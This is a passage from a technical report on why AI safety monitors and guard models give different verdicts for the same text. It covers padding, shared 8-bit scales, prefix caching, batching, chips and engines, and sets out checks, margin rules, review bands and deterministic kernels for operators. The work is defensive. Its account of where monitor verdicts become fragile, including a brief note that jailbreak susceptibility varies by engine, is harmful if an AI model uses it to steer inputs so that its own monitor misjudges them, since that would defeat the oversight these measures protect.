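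Changing the padding altered 20.1% of labels in 176,778 comparisons with GPT-2 models and none in the same number of comparisons with BERT-type models, which pad on the right. To confirm the cause, the researchers trained GPT-2 models that numbered only the real tokens, starting from zero. None of these models' 25,986 labels changed, but 5,769 did when the researchers restored the old numbering.

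Most recent language models represent positions by the distance between tokens, so they should not have this fault. The study found no label changes from padding in Qwen3 or ModernBERT, which both do this. A scoring head can still introduce a similar fault if it takes its score from a fixed column or includes padding in an average. Such mistakes changed at least 3 of 64 labels and as many as all 64, depending on the model and the rule.

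Such input changes can flip even confident verdicts. Among predictions where the top logit led by at least 4, different padding changed 363 of 120,751 labels, while changing the number format or moving to the 8-bit CPU service changed none in 3.65 million comparisons. If a monitor's verdict flips despite a large lead, the tester should check for a change in the input before investigating the arithmetic.

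**Shared scales.** The study also found that the content of other texts in the batch can affect a verdict. Some 8-bit systems convert the model's internal values to integers by dividing them by a scale and rounding. They calculate the scale from the largest value in the whole batch. Suppose the integers run from −127 to 127. If the largest value is 12.7, the scale is 0.1, and 0.34 is stored as 3, which represents 0.3. If another user's text raises the largest value to 25.4, the scale becomes 0.2, and 0.34 is stored as 2, which represents 0.4.

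With this method, changing only the other texts in the batch changed 2.1% of the fully generative models' labels at batch size 8 and 3.6% at batch size 256. BERT models were barely affected. Fixing the scale in advance removed the effect completely, and a scale calculated separately for each request does not depend on the other requests. Operators of 8-bit monitors therefore need to know how their software sets its scales.

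Moving classifiers from a 32-bit GPU service to an 8-bit CPU service changed 0.3% of the labels from BERT classifiers and 5.6% of those from fully generative ones. In separate tests, changing only the device flipped no labels in 128 comparisons for each type, while 8-bit arithmetic flipped a few on either device. The main cause was therefore probably the switch to 8-bit arithmetic rather than the change of device.

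These rates come from small models trained on everyday classification tasks, so they are poor estimates for a guard model with billions of parameters. The mechanisms depend on how the software handles positions, number formats and scales, and a tester can check each one directly.

### Cached prefixes

Many monitors begin every prompt with the same policy, so their servers can reuse stored results for that part. This prefix cache saves time but changes how many tokens the chip processes together, which may change the order in which it adds numbers.

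*Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) measured the consequences for an agent that uses tools over several turns. Each configuration ran the same 80 episodes with greedy decoding and one request at a time, which ruled out batch-size effects. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token and log-probability across ten configurations on two engines, llama.cpp and vLLM.

Many episodes went differently with the cache on than with it off. In the first set of runs, with Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, this happened in 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. In a larger follow-up that presented the episodes in ten random orders, the rates were 37.4% and 82.5%. On vLLM, the rates for the two 16-bit models in the study were 62.5% and 53.8%.

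With 3-bit weights, the cache changed the gap between the two leading tokens 4.9 times as much as with 16-bit weights. Near-ties between tokens, which could also have raised the divergence rate, became only about 1.2 times as common. To test the cause, the study converted the 4-bit weights to a 16-bit file, keeping their values almost unchanged, and ran them with the 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The main problem was therefore the way llama.cpp calculates with compressed weights, and other engines may behave differently.

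Repeated runs with the cache on could also give different results. llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations, on by default, and searches it for one with a similar beginning when a new request arrives. With this second cache on, 31 of 80 episodes changed between runs, compared with only one when it was off. Restoring the same cache contents before each request gave the same result every time, so the server was not behaving randomly. The contents depended on earlier requests and could not be determined from the new request alone.

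A small difference has many chances to grow in an agent episode, because the episode contains about ten requests and each reply affects the next one. A monitor makes a single call, so it is closer to the study's tests on school mathematics questions. With 16-bit weights, the cached and uncached answers differed in wording or content on 2 of 100 questions. With 4-bit weights, they differed on 45.4% of 500 questions, but only 12 answers changed in correctness. Some became right and others became wrong, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

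The state of the cache can change a monitor's result even when the model, prompt, batch size and chip are identical, which can easily mislead an investigator. In service, a monitor has usually stored its policy text before a request arrives. If the investigator starts a fresh server and sends the request once, the cache is empty and the server calculates everything from the beginning.

### Experts, chips and engines

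Some large models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a tiny numerical change can send the token to a different expert. The next calculation uses different weights, so the numerical difference can become much larger.

*Variational Routing* (2026) tested how sensitive this choice is by adding random noise separately at each routing layer and comparing the experts selected with and without it. Noise with a standard deviation of just 0.5% of the average length of a token's vector sharply reduced agreement. Rounding probably produces much less noise than that, so the experiment does not show how often routing changes in service.

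Routing by itself does not make a model random. Cankaya ran several mixture-of-experts models on contexts of about 120,000 tokens, and repeated runs matched bit for bit for every model except Kimi-K2-Thinking, where atomic additions in an integer kernel caused the differences. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that changes in batch size and hardware are a particular problem for reinforcement learning with such models because they make training unstable.

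The number of chips can change the numbers if the chips share the work within each layer. In this arrangement, called tensor parallelism, each chip adds up part of a long sum and the chips then combine their totals. Going from one chip to two can therefore change the order of addition, as splitting the sum did in the worked example.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same competition mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs for each number of GPUs. Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied by more than 4%. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size don't prevent this, because the partial sums still depend on the number of GPUs.

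Changing the type of chip also changes the numbers, because the software often selects different kernels and the circuits that multiply matrices round differently from one generation to the next. Cooper and colleagues compared NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 using the same software, three models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Under greedy decoding in bf16, the models produced different text on at least two of the chips for between 31% and 100% of problems. The answers were often long, so these figures are far too high for a guard model that writes one word.

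Even a restart on the same chip can change the numbers if the software tunes its kernels by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine matrix shapes on each of three chips, and only three shapes got the same settings on all the chips. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the settings for one of the nine shapes, because some candidates were almost equally fast.

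The choice of inference engine can change results substantially, for reasons that have little to do with rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on an H100 with five engines and a reference implementation. They used greedy decoding, the same 16-bit format and one request at a time. The choice of engine changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

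An average difference between engines is not very informative. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored between 78.2% and 78.5% on a mathematics test with four of six engines, but 73.5% with LMDeploy and 61.9% with Ollama. Pape and colleagues traced such differences partly to numerical causes, including prefix caching and specialized kernels, and partly to default settings for processing logits. Operators can correct a default setting once they know about it, without special arithmetic.

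The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat its safety training, varied by 8.9 points between engines. The result is for a monitored model, not a monitor, but a team that tests a guard model on one engine and deploys it on another could see a similar gap.

### Several items in one prompt

Batching can also mean that a moderation system grades several items in one prompt. Regrouping those items changes the model's input rather than the order of addition, because the model reads the other items and any verdicts it has already written before it answers.

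*Judged in Company* (October 2026) tested whether grouping items differently changes a model's decisions, using 2,000 items per task divided at random into prompts of 25. The tasks included judging whether social media comments were harmful and grading short answers. On these two tasks, a new random division changed 11% to 22% of decisions for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for four larger models.

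To separate the effect of regrouping from ordinary instability, the study also renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of together. In the smaller models, regrouping changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more decisions than the most disruptive of these controls. On an easier task, deciding whether reviews were favourable, regrouping changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

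The researchers edited either the neighbouring texts or the earlier verdicts within a single generation, and each kind of edit changed many of the decisions that followed. A majority vote over fifteen random groupings still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases.

To replay a verdict from such a system, an operator therefore needs the entire prompt, with the items in their original order. Reproducing the arithmetic perfectly would not help if the operator sent only the disputed item.

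### An order of checks

Before changing anything, the tester should repeat the call several times under conditions that are as constant as possible. If the logits still differ, the likely cause is a kernel whose results depend on timing, and trying a different kernel should show whether it is. If the logits match, some condition must have changed between the original runs. The checks below start with those that are easy to run or that can explain large differences.

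1. Compare the token numbers that went into the model, including padding and positions. The visible text is not enough. Cooper and colleagues found that a Llama 3.2 prompt template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. In one case, this made 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between chips when none otherwise would have.

2. Check the model version, including the tokenizer and any separately stored changes to the weights. On a self-hosted server, comparing cryptographic hashes of the files will reveal a difference. With a hosted monitor, the tester usually has to rely on the provider's version name.

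3. Inspect the sampler. The temperature, seed, output limit and the engine's default settings should all match. If the raw logits are identical but the output differs, the cause lies in the sampler or in later software such as the parser, and the tester can skip the remaining checks.

4. Turn off prefix caching and restart the server before each run. The tester should confirm that this worked, because *Same Request, Different Answer* found that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place. vLLM omitted the number of cached tokens from its replies even while its own log showed the cache in heavy use.

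5. Vary the batch. The request should run alone and then with as many other requests as it originally had, of similar lengths. Harmless filler text will normally do for these. If the monitor calculates an 8-bit scale over the whole batch, the tester needs the original neighbours.

6. Compare the number format, the compression method and the kernels that handle it, then repeat both runs in 32-bit arithmetic if the model fits in memory. Rounding differences should shrink dramatically. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, 32-bit calculation reduced the share of problems that diverged between chips to 0.51% or less. If the gap stays about as large as before, the tester should go back to the input.

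7. Test the hardware last, because it is usually the most expensive condition to vary. This includes the chip model and the number of chips that share each layer. The software versions and batch size should stay the same on both machines, since a difference in either could otherwise pass for an effect of the chip.

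## Which verdicts are at risk

Changing the batch size or kernel slightly shifts the logits of almost every text, but few labels flip. A label flips only if the shift is large enough to reverse the order of the top two classes or move a score across its threshold. The size of the shift depends mainly on the serving stack, and the shift needed to flip the label depends on the text. A designer who measures both can identify many of the verdicts at risk without running every call twice.

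### Why most labels survive

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on each of ten questions, in batches filled with other randomly chosen questions. They used three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. The logits varied by similar amounts regardless of the token's probability. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, but hardly at all when they were near 0 or 1.

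The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, accounts for the difference. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on g, its logit minus the other's:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If rounding raises g from 0 to 0.125 for one text, p rises from 50.0% to 53.1%. If it raises g from 4.6 to 4.725 for another, p rises only from 99.0% to 99.1%. The label changes when g changes sign, so rounding would have to lower g by more than 4.6 to change the second text's label.

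Experiments confirm that the range of logit gaps at risk can be narrow. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 next-token predictions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, run first alone and then in a batch of 32, using the 16-bit format fp16. The leading token changed in 62 cases, all with a logit gap below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the predictions had so small a gap. They also tested whether batch size, position in the text and the model's own uncertainty, among other factors, predicted the size of the shift. Only the number format made a large difference. However, Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, so an operator should test the effect of batch size on the monitor's own stack.

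### The margin rule

Kasa and colleagues prove a condition under which a label cannot change. It uses the total variation distance between two runs, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁, p₂, … are the class probabilities in the first run, and q₁, q₂, … are those in the second. The formula halves the sum because any probability one class gains must come from the others, so the full sum counts each shift twice. No single class's probability can change by more than TV.

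Now let m be the margin in the first run, measured in probability. The leading class can lose at most TV and its rival can gain at most TV, so the margin shrinks by at most twice that amount. The label therefore cannot change if

m > 2 × TV

Suppose a monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.52 and "safe" 0.48, a margin of 0.04. If the second run gives 0.51 and 0.49, TV is 0.01. A shift of this size can't change the label in either direction, because twice the TV is 0.02, which is less than the margin. A shift of 0.03 can change the label, because 2 × 0.03 is more than 0.04. The label changes if the shift is towards "safe", which gives 0.49 and 0.51, but not if it is towards "unsafe", which gives 0.55 and 0.45.

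A small margin thus makes a flip possible but not certain. In one of Kasa and colleagues' tests, on film reviews in bf16, all 375 labels that flipped when the batch changed had margins within the bound, as the proof requires, but only 56.5% of the cases within the bound flipped.

For a fixed threshold t, the action cannot change if the score is further than TV from t. The factor of two disappears because only the score moves. With a threshold of 0.30, a score of 0.34 is safe from any shift smaller than 0.04. A two-class label is the special case t = 0.5, where a score of 0.52 lies 0.02 from the threshold, half its margin of 0.04.

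Both rules hold whatever caused the shift, but applying them requires the value of TV, which nobody knows until the second run. In practice, the tester runs a sample of texts under different loads and uses the observed shifts as a guide. A fault that changes the model's input, such as the padding fault in the GPT-2 classifiers, can produce shifts large enough to flip even a confident label.

### How coarse bf16 is

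If both classes have bf16 logits between 16 and 32, where the step is 0.125, the gap between them must be a multiple of 0.125. A two-class monitor can then produce only certain probabilities:

| Logit gap | Leading class | Other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| 0.375 | 59.3% | 40.7% |

Such a monitor can never output a score of 51%. A score of 53%, which may look like a slight preference, is one rounding step from an exact tie. In a tie, the inference engine that *LLM-42* builds on picks the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, so vocabulary order could decide between "safe" and "unsafe".

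Many changed tokens come from ties between the two leading logits. *FACT* (2026) compared ordinary decoding with speculative decoding, in which a process that needs less compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. In bf16, given the same preceding text, the two methods chose different tokens at 128 of 12,800 positions. At all 128, the two leading logits were at most two bf16 steps apart, and about 92% were exact ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, the methods agreed at all 52,224 positions tested.

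In the model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were six steps or fewer in both fp16 and bf16. A bf16 step is eight times as large as an fp16 step, so six steps came to 0.375 in bf16 and 0.047 in fp16. Running the same 32,640 predictions in each format on one chip gave 320 flips in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

Those figures come from one small model, and others can be much noisier. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured shifts in the 50 leading logits on a set of calibration prompts. The largest shift was 0.52 for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.21 for Qwen2.5-7B. For logits, the margin rule requires a gap of more than twice the largest shift, or about 1.0 for Llama and 8.4 for Qwen. In a two-class verdict, these gaps correspond to probabilities of roughly 74% and 99.98% for the more likely class.

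The largest shift seen in a sample may not be the largest possible. Judging by the calibration prompts, steps with gaps above 1.8 were safe for Llama-3.1-8B. But when Chu and colleagues rechecked every step with a gap below 2.0, only 98.3% of whole outputs matched the reference. All outputs matched at the next threshold they tested, 4.0.

### One token or two hundred

If a judge reasons before giving its verdict, rounding at any step can change that verdict, whereas a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" straight away has only one step where this can happen.

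Chu and colleagues measured how often batching changes the token a model chooses at a single step. They ran five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, using greedy decoding, and compared the batched outputs with a reference whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size. They stopped counting at the first difference in each output, because the inputs to later steps are no longer the same. Batching changed the token at between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps, depending on the model and the problems.

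These rates look small, but they compound. If each step changes with probability r, independently of the others, the probability of at least one change in n steps is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.5% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 20-token output would have a 10% chance of a change, and a 1,000-token output a 99% chance.

Once one token changes, the text that follows usually changes too. *LLM-42* ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again under a steady load, with each request producing 512 tokens. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. *FACT* shows the same effect. The two decoding methods agreed at 99% of positions when they continued the same text, but at only 79.9% when each continued its own output.

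The formula assumes independent steps, which can be a good approximation for similar texts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a fine-tuned model on 256 school mathematics questions, with answers averaging 119 tokens. Batching changed 197 of about 30,000 steps. Independent changes at that rate would alter about 54% of the answers, and 53.8% differed.

For mixed traffic, the formula can overstate the risk because near-ties cluster in certain texts. Suppose half of all texts have no fragile steps and the other half have a rate of 1% per step. The average is 0.5%, but only 43% of 200-token outputs would change. Real workloads also differ widely. *LLM-42* checks generated tokens in groups against a repeatable recomputation. It found mismatches in 3,351 groups across 4,096 requests based on scientific articles, but in only 96 groups across the same number of chat requests, although outputs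 averaged about 200 tokens in both sets.

Verdicts from judges that reason at length may be harder to reproduce than the averages suggest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that reasoning models often give their two most likely tokens almost equal probabilities. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the one model trained for reasoning chose a different token at more than 1% of steps on all three problem sets.

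However, a judge whose reasoning begins "This request asks for" in one run and "The user wants" in another may still reach the same verdict. In the prefix-cache experiments described earlier, only about one in twenty of the mathematics answers that differed had changed between right and wrong. If a judge behaved similarly, a 63% chance of changed text would mean about a 3% chance of a changed verdict. That is still about six times the 0.5% for a single step. An operator would have to measure the real figure for each judge.

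Reasoning also makes the final score a poor guide to risk. By the time a judge has written "so this violates the policy", the probability of "unsafe" as the next word may be close to 1, even if an early near-tie led the argument to that conclusion. Kasa and colleagues show that greedy decoding is certain to repeat only if the gap at every step exceeds twice the largest shift at that step, so a large gap at the verdict token doesn't guarantee that the text before it will repeat.

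### Short verdicts, stored scores and review bands

A designer can reduce the number of flips without replacing any kernels. The measures below make it less likely that a difference in the logits will change the verdict, or they make that risk visible. None of them makes the logits bit-reproducible, because the order of addition still depends on the batch.

The simplest measure is to ask for the verdict in the first token. This also saves compute, because the model writes almost nothing. However, it may reduce accuracy on cases that need thought, and it can make a judge's decisions less consistent with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found this loss of consistency, including on easy comparisons, when judges were told to decide without giving an explanation. For example, a judge's separate scores for two answers matched its direct choice between them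 less often. Asking for the explanation after the verdict gives reviewers something to read but cannot improve the decision.

Storing the score with each verdict takes almost no compute. It doesn't prevent flips, but it lets someone check later whether a verdict was close. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an output is to numerical noise. This means saving the logits of both labels for a one-token verdict, and the gap at every step for a judge, because the gap at the last step can be misleading.

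An operator can set a review band around the threshold and, while the monitor is running, send every score inside it for a second decision by a person or by a slower, more repeatable computation. Kasa and colleagues tested a computational fallback on a film-review classifier that normally ran in bf16 in batches of 32. The fallback ran each text alone in 32-bit arithmetic. They chose the width of the band using 547 texts and tested it on 1,274 others.

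The system recomputed 22.45% of the texts to protect the label, and caught all 44 labels on which the two computations disagreed. It recomputed only 4.00% to protect a fixed threshold of 0.8, but caught 18 of 21 changed actions. Even after catching 44 out of 44, the system could still miss up to about 7% of such disagreements in the long run. The extra computing load is also higher than the percentages suggest, because 32-bit arithmetic without batching takes more chip time per text.

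The width of the band is best set in logits, because the same logit shift moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. If a two-class monitor's logit gap can shift by 0.375 in either direction, the band around a threshold of 0.30 should run from about 0.23 to 0.38. Around HaloGuard's threshold of 0.975, the same shift would give a band from 0.964 to 0.983.

If people review the cases in the band, its edges become two new thresholds. A score just below the band in one run can fall inside it in the next, so the system may allow a text the first time and send it for review the second. But a text can only go from allowed to blocked if its score crosses the entire band. The more traffic falls in the band, the more time reviewers need.

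### Majority votes

Another option is to call the monitor several times and take the most common answer. If a single call returns "unsafe" with probability p, and the calls are independent, the majority of three calls is "unsafe" with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table shows how often two three-call votes on the same text would give different verdicts.

| Chance of "unsafe" in one call | Single calls | Three votes each | Eleven votes each |
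|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 32.0% | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48.9% | 46.5% |

Majority voting over repeated calls works well for texts whose verdicts are already fairly stable, but barely helps with the closest cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it took an average of 11 calls to match the majority verdict of 50 calls with 95% probability, and 15 for the most variable questions. These figures are rough, because the study was small and the smaller samples were drawn from the same 50 calls. They still imply that voting would cost more than ten times as much as a single call.

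Voting also helps only if the calls can return different answers. At temperature zero, repeated calls to an idle server often return the same bits, so the extra votes add no information. Sampling at a higher temperature varies the answers, but it deliberately adds randomness that the vote then has to average out.

A majority vote over several calls may give the same verdict each time and still be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined a judge that checked coding work against a list of criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, a single call was right less than half the time. For these, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one call to 4.4% with a vote of five, because voting favored the more common answer, which was wrong.

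The overall effect on accuracy depends on the mix of cases. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run would on average, and that switching off sampling reduced accuracy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on legal documents, making three identical calls tripled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points on the main set.

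*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) describes a way to predict whether majority voting will make a monitor more accurate, by calling it twice on each text in a set with known answers. If the calls are independent, a majority vote of three is guaranteed to be more accurate on average than a single call when texts with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as texts with two wrong answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 900 get two right answers, 70 get one and 30 get none. A single call is right 93.5% of the time. Liu's bounds put the accuracy of a three-vote majority between 93.8% and 96.7%, before allowing for sampling error in the counts.

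### Training for wider margins

The designer can also train the model to produce fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried this by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, M − g)

Here g is the gap between the two largest logits, M is the gap the designer wants, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when g exceeds M. M is set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured shifts, for the same reason as in the margin rule.

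On school mathematics questions, the number of changed tokens fell by 35% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from 197 to 128. The share of answers that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 35.9% to 33.1%. A smaller target gap prevented fewer changes and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The remaining flips occurred at the same median gap as before, 0.125. Training had made near-ties rarer but had not made the hardware's shifts smaller. The benefit also did not extend beyond the training material. A model trained on mathematics showed no improvement on programming problems. This is a serious limitation for a monitor, because attackers deliberately send texts unlike those in its training set.

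All the training experiments used models with at most about 0.5 billion parameters, and none of the models was a safety monitor. In a separate test, ordinary fine-tuning on relevant text, without the penalty, reduced flips by 22% and improved the model's predictions. A team that plans to fine-tune its monitor anyway should therefore measure the flip rate afterward, before giving up accuracy for wider margins. If it adds the penalty, it needs to choose its thresholds again, because the training changes the scores.

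## Serving the monitor so that it returns the same bits

Wide margins and review bands protect many verdicts, but the scores behind them still vary with the server's load. To reproduce the scores exactly, the operator has to keep the order of addition the same every time the monitor reads a given text. The simplest way is to process each request alone. Other methods let requests share a batch and either change the kernels, fix the batch size or check the output afterwards. All these methods assume that the chip model, software version and number format stay the same.

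### One request at a time

According to the documentation of SGLang, another popular open-source inference engine, users can make output more repeatable by turning off the prefix cache and sending only one request at a time. The same text then always produces tensors of the same shape, so the software should select the same kernels and add the numbers in the same order. If the engine cuts a long prompt into chunks, it cuts it the same way each time, because no other request takes up space in the batch.

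According to the documentation, results are only "mostly deterministic". Kernels that use atomic additions can still produce different results between runs, and an engine that tunes its kernels at startup may pick different ones after a restart. The operator should therefore fix the kernel settings and compare the logits over many reruns, including some after a server restart.

Running requests one at a time greatly reduces throughput for a judge that writes out its reasoning, because a chip can generate many replies at once almost as fast as it generates one. In a test in *LLM-42*, a server produced 845 tokens per second with 10 requests running and 931 with 11. Each request received about 85 tokens per second in both cases, so running them one at a time might cut the server's output by around nine-tenths.

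A guard model that writes one word loses much less speed when prompts are read one at a time, because a single long text is enough to keep the chip busy. *CoRun* tested the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B-A22B with prompts modelled on production traffic. A server that read prompts one at a time took about 30 seconds to read the first 256. Ordinary vLLM read all 300 in 20 seconds, while also writing replies.

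Turning off the prefix cache also makes the server process the monitor's policy again for every request. If the policy is 2,000 tokens long, the server processes 2,100 tokens to judge a 100-token chat message, 21 times as many as with the cache. For a 30,000-token agent transcript, the increase is only 7%. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that results repeated when the cache contents were the same, so an operator may be able to avoid the extra processing by loading the policy into the cache at startup and reusing exactly that part for every request.

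### Kernels that ignore the size of the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

**Normalization** rescales each token's vector. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides a vector of d numbers by √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), so the kernel must add d squares for every token. A batch-invariant kernel assigns each token's sum to one group of threads, which always adds in the same order. It does this even when a batch of only a few tokens leaves much of the chip idle.

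**Matrix multiplication** must divide the work in the same way for every batch size. In the earlier example with the products 256, 1, 1 and −256, a kernel that never splits the sum returns 0 whether or not the server is busy. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the loss of speed is usually tolerable, because splitting helps most when both the batch and the model's vectors are small, and language models have large vectors.

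**Attention** combines information from all earlier tokens, whose intermediate results are stored in a cache. Some kernels add up the cached tokens and the new tokens separately, so the result depends on how many tokens were already in the cache. To avoid this, a batch-invariant kernel first writes the new tokens into the cache, then processes all the tokens the same way.

Attention kernels also divide a long history among several groups of threads. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of pieces to suit the load, so it may cut 1,000 tokens into two pieces of 500 or four of 250. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic kernels, which use pieces of a fixed size instead. If the size is 256, the boundaries always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768, and only the last piece is shorter.

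To test its batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. Standard vLLM returned 80 different texts. With the new kernels, all 1,000 were identical.

In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel, which is 61.5% longer than standard. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own deterministic version.

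Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the extra time. *CoRun* breaks down one decode step of Qwen3-235B-A22B, in which batch-invariant normalization added 0.20 milliseconds and attention added 13.97. Each of the model's four groups of matrix multiplications added between 8.61 and 19.16 milliseconds.

Part of this slowdown may come from a lack of tuning. *LLM-42* found that the lab's matrix kernel had a peak speed 63% lower than NVIDIA's standard library, partly because the kernel did not use several features of recent chips. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) measured an average slowdown of only 5% for its own simple batch-invariant kernel on consumer graphics cards.

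For text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication made the results bit-identical across batch shapes in all 64 test cases and removed the remaining label flips in bf16. It added almost no latency at batch size 1, but at large batch sizes latency rose to between 1.3 and 1.5 times that of the standard kernels. The batch-invariant kernels also give slightly different scores from the standard ones, so an operator should switch them on before choosing a monitor's thresholds.

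### What the engines now support

Operators no longer have to write these kernels themselves. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, they can turn on batch-invariant mode by setting one environment variable. The mode runs on NVIDIA chips from the A100 onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips, and it works with random sampling if the request includes a seed. If several chips share each layer, the mode adds their partial results in a fixed order. With this mode on, Kadadekar's count of changed labels fell from 22 out of 55 to none.

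vLLM still describes the feature as a beta version. The documentation lists the models that its developers have tested, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. There is no dedicated guard model on the list, although OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on gpt-oss. A fine-tuned model with the same architecture will probably run the same kernels, but a classifier with a new scoring head adds an operation that those tests did not cover.

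SGLang has a similar mode, which the operator selects when starting the server. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* shows that the prefix cache works in this mode with the FlashAttention 3 and Triton attention kernels, but not with FlashInfer. The cache matters for a monitor that begins every prompt with the same long policy, because it lets the server avoid reprocessing the policy each time.

*Vosti* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model. V4 has two attention kernels for decode. One processes each sequence on a single processing unit of the chip, which is efficient when there are many sequences. The other spreads a sequence over several units, which saves time when there are few. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the bits. *CoRun* lists debugging and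 reproducible training among DeepSeek's reasons for deterministic execution.

A deterministic mode may fail on models and chips that its developers have not tested. Yang and colleagues tested the first version of vLLM's deterministic mode on two consumer graphics cards, sending 1,000 identical requests at once. None of the five small models they tested was batch-invariant, and one prompt to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 632 different outputs. This result is weak evidence about the current version, which supports many more models and chips, but it shows why an operator should test the mode with the actual monitor, using long outputs and several prompts.

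### A stricter definition and a proof

Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server, and *Vosti*, from September 2026, proposes a definition of deterministic inference that covers the others as well. A system is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt, initial sampler state, model and configuration produce bit-identical logits and the same token at every output position that both reach. If one run has produced five tokens and the other eight, the first five must match.

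The definition says nothing about whether the answers are correct. An engine that returned zeros for every text would satisfy it.

The study then tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition on an NVIDIA H200, with two attention kernels for each engine. It compared the complete set of logits after changing one of the following:

- the size of the batch or the order of the requests in it
- the size of the chunks into which the engine cut the prompt
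- whether the model had written the earlier tokens itself (decode) or read them as part of a prompt (prefill)
- whether the start of the prompt came from the prefix cache

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang with the Triton kernel passed every test of batching and chunking, but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, and in 13 of 14 with the prefix cache. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons of every kind.

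| Deterministic mode on Gemma 3 4B | Batch | Chunks | Prefill and decode | Prefix cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

Differences from batching, chunking and caching can affect a guard model's verdict, but differences between prefill and decode cannot, because the model's first token always comes from prefill. With vLLM, changing the chunk size altered Gemma's logits in every comparison, and the chunks of a long transcript may change when other requests compete for space.

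The failure rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths close to the points where the software changes its behaviour. A change in the bits also usually doesn't change the label. vLLM's current list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3.

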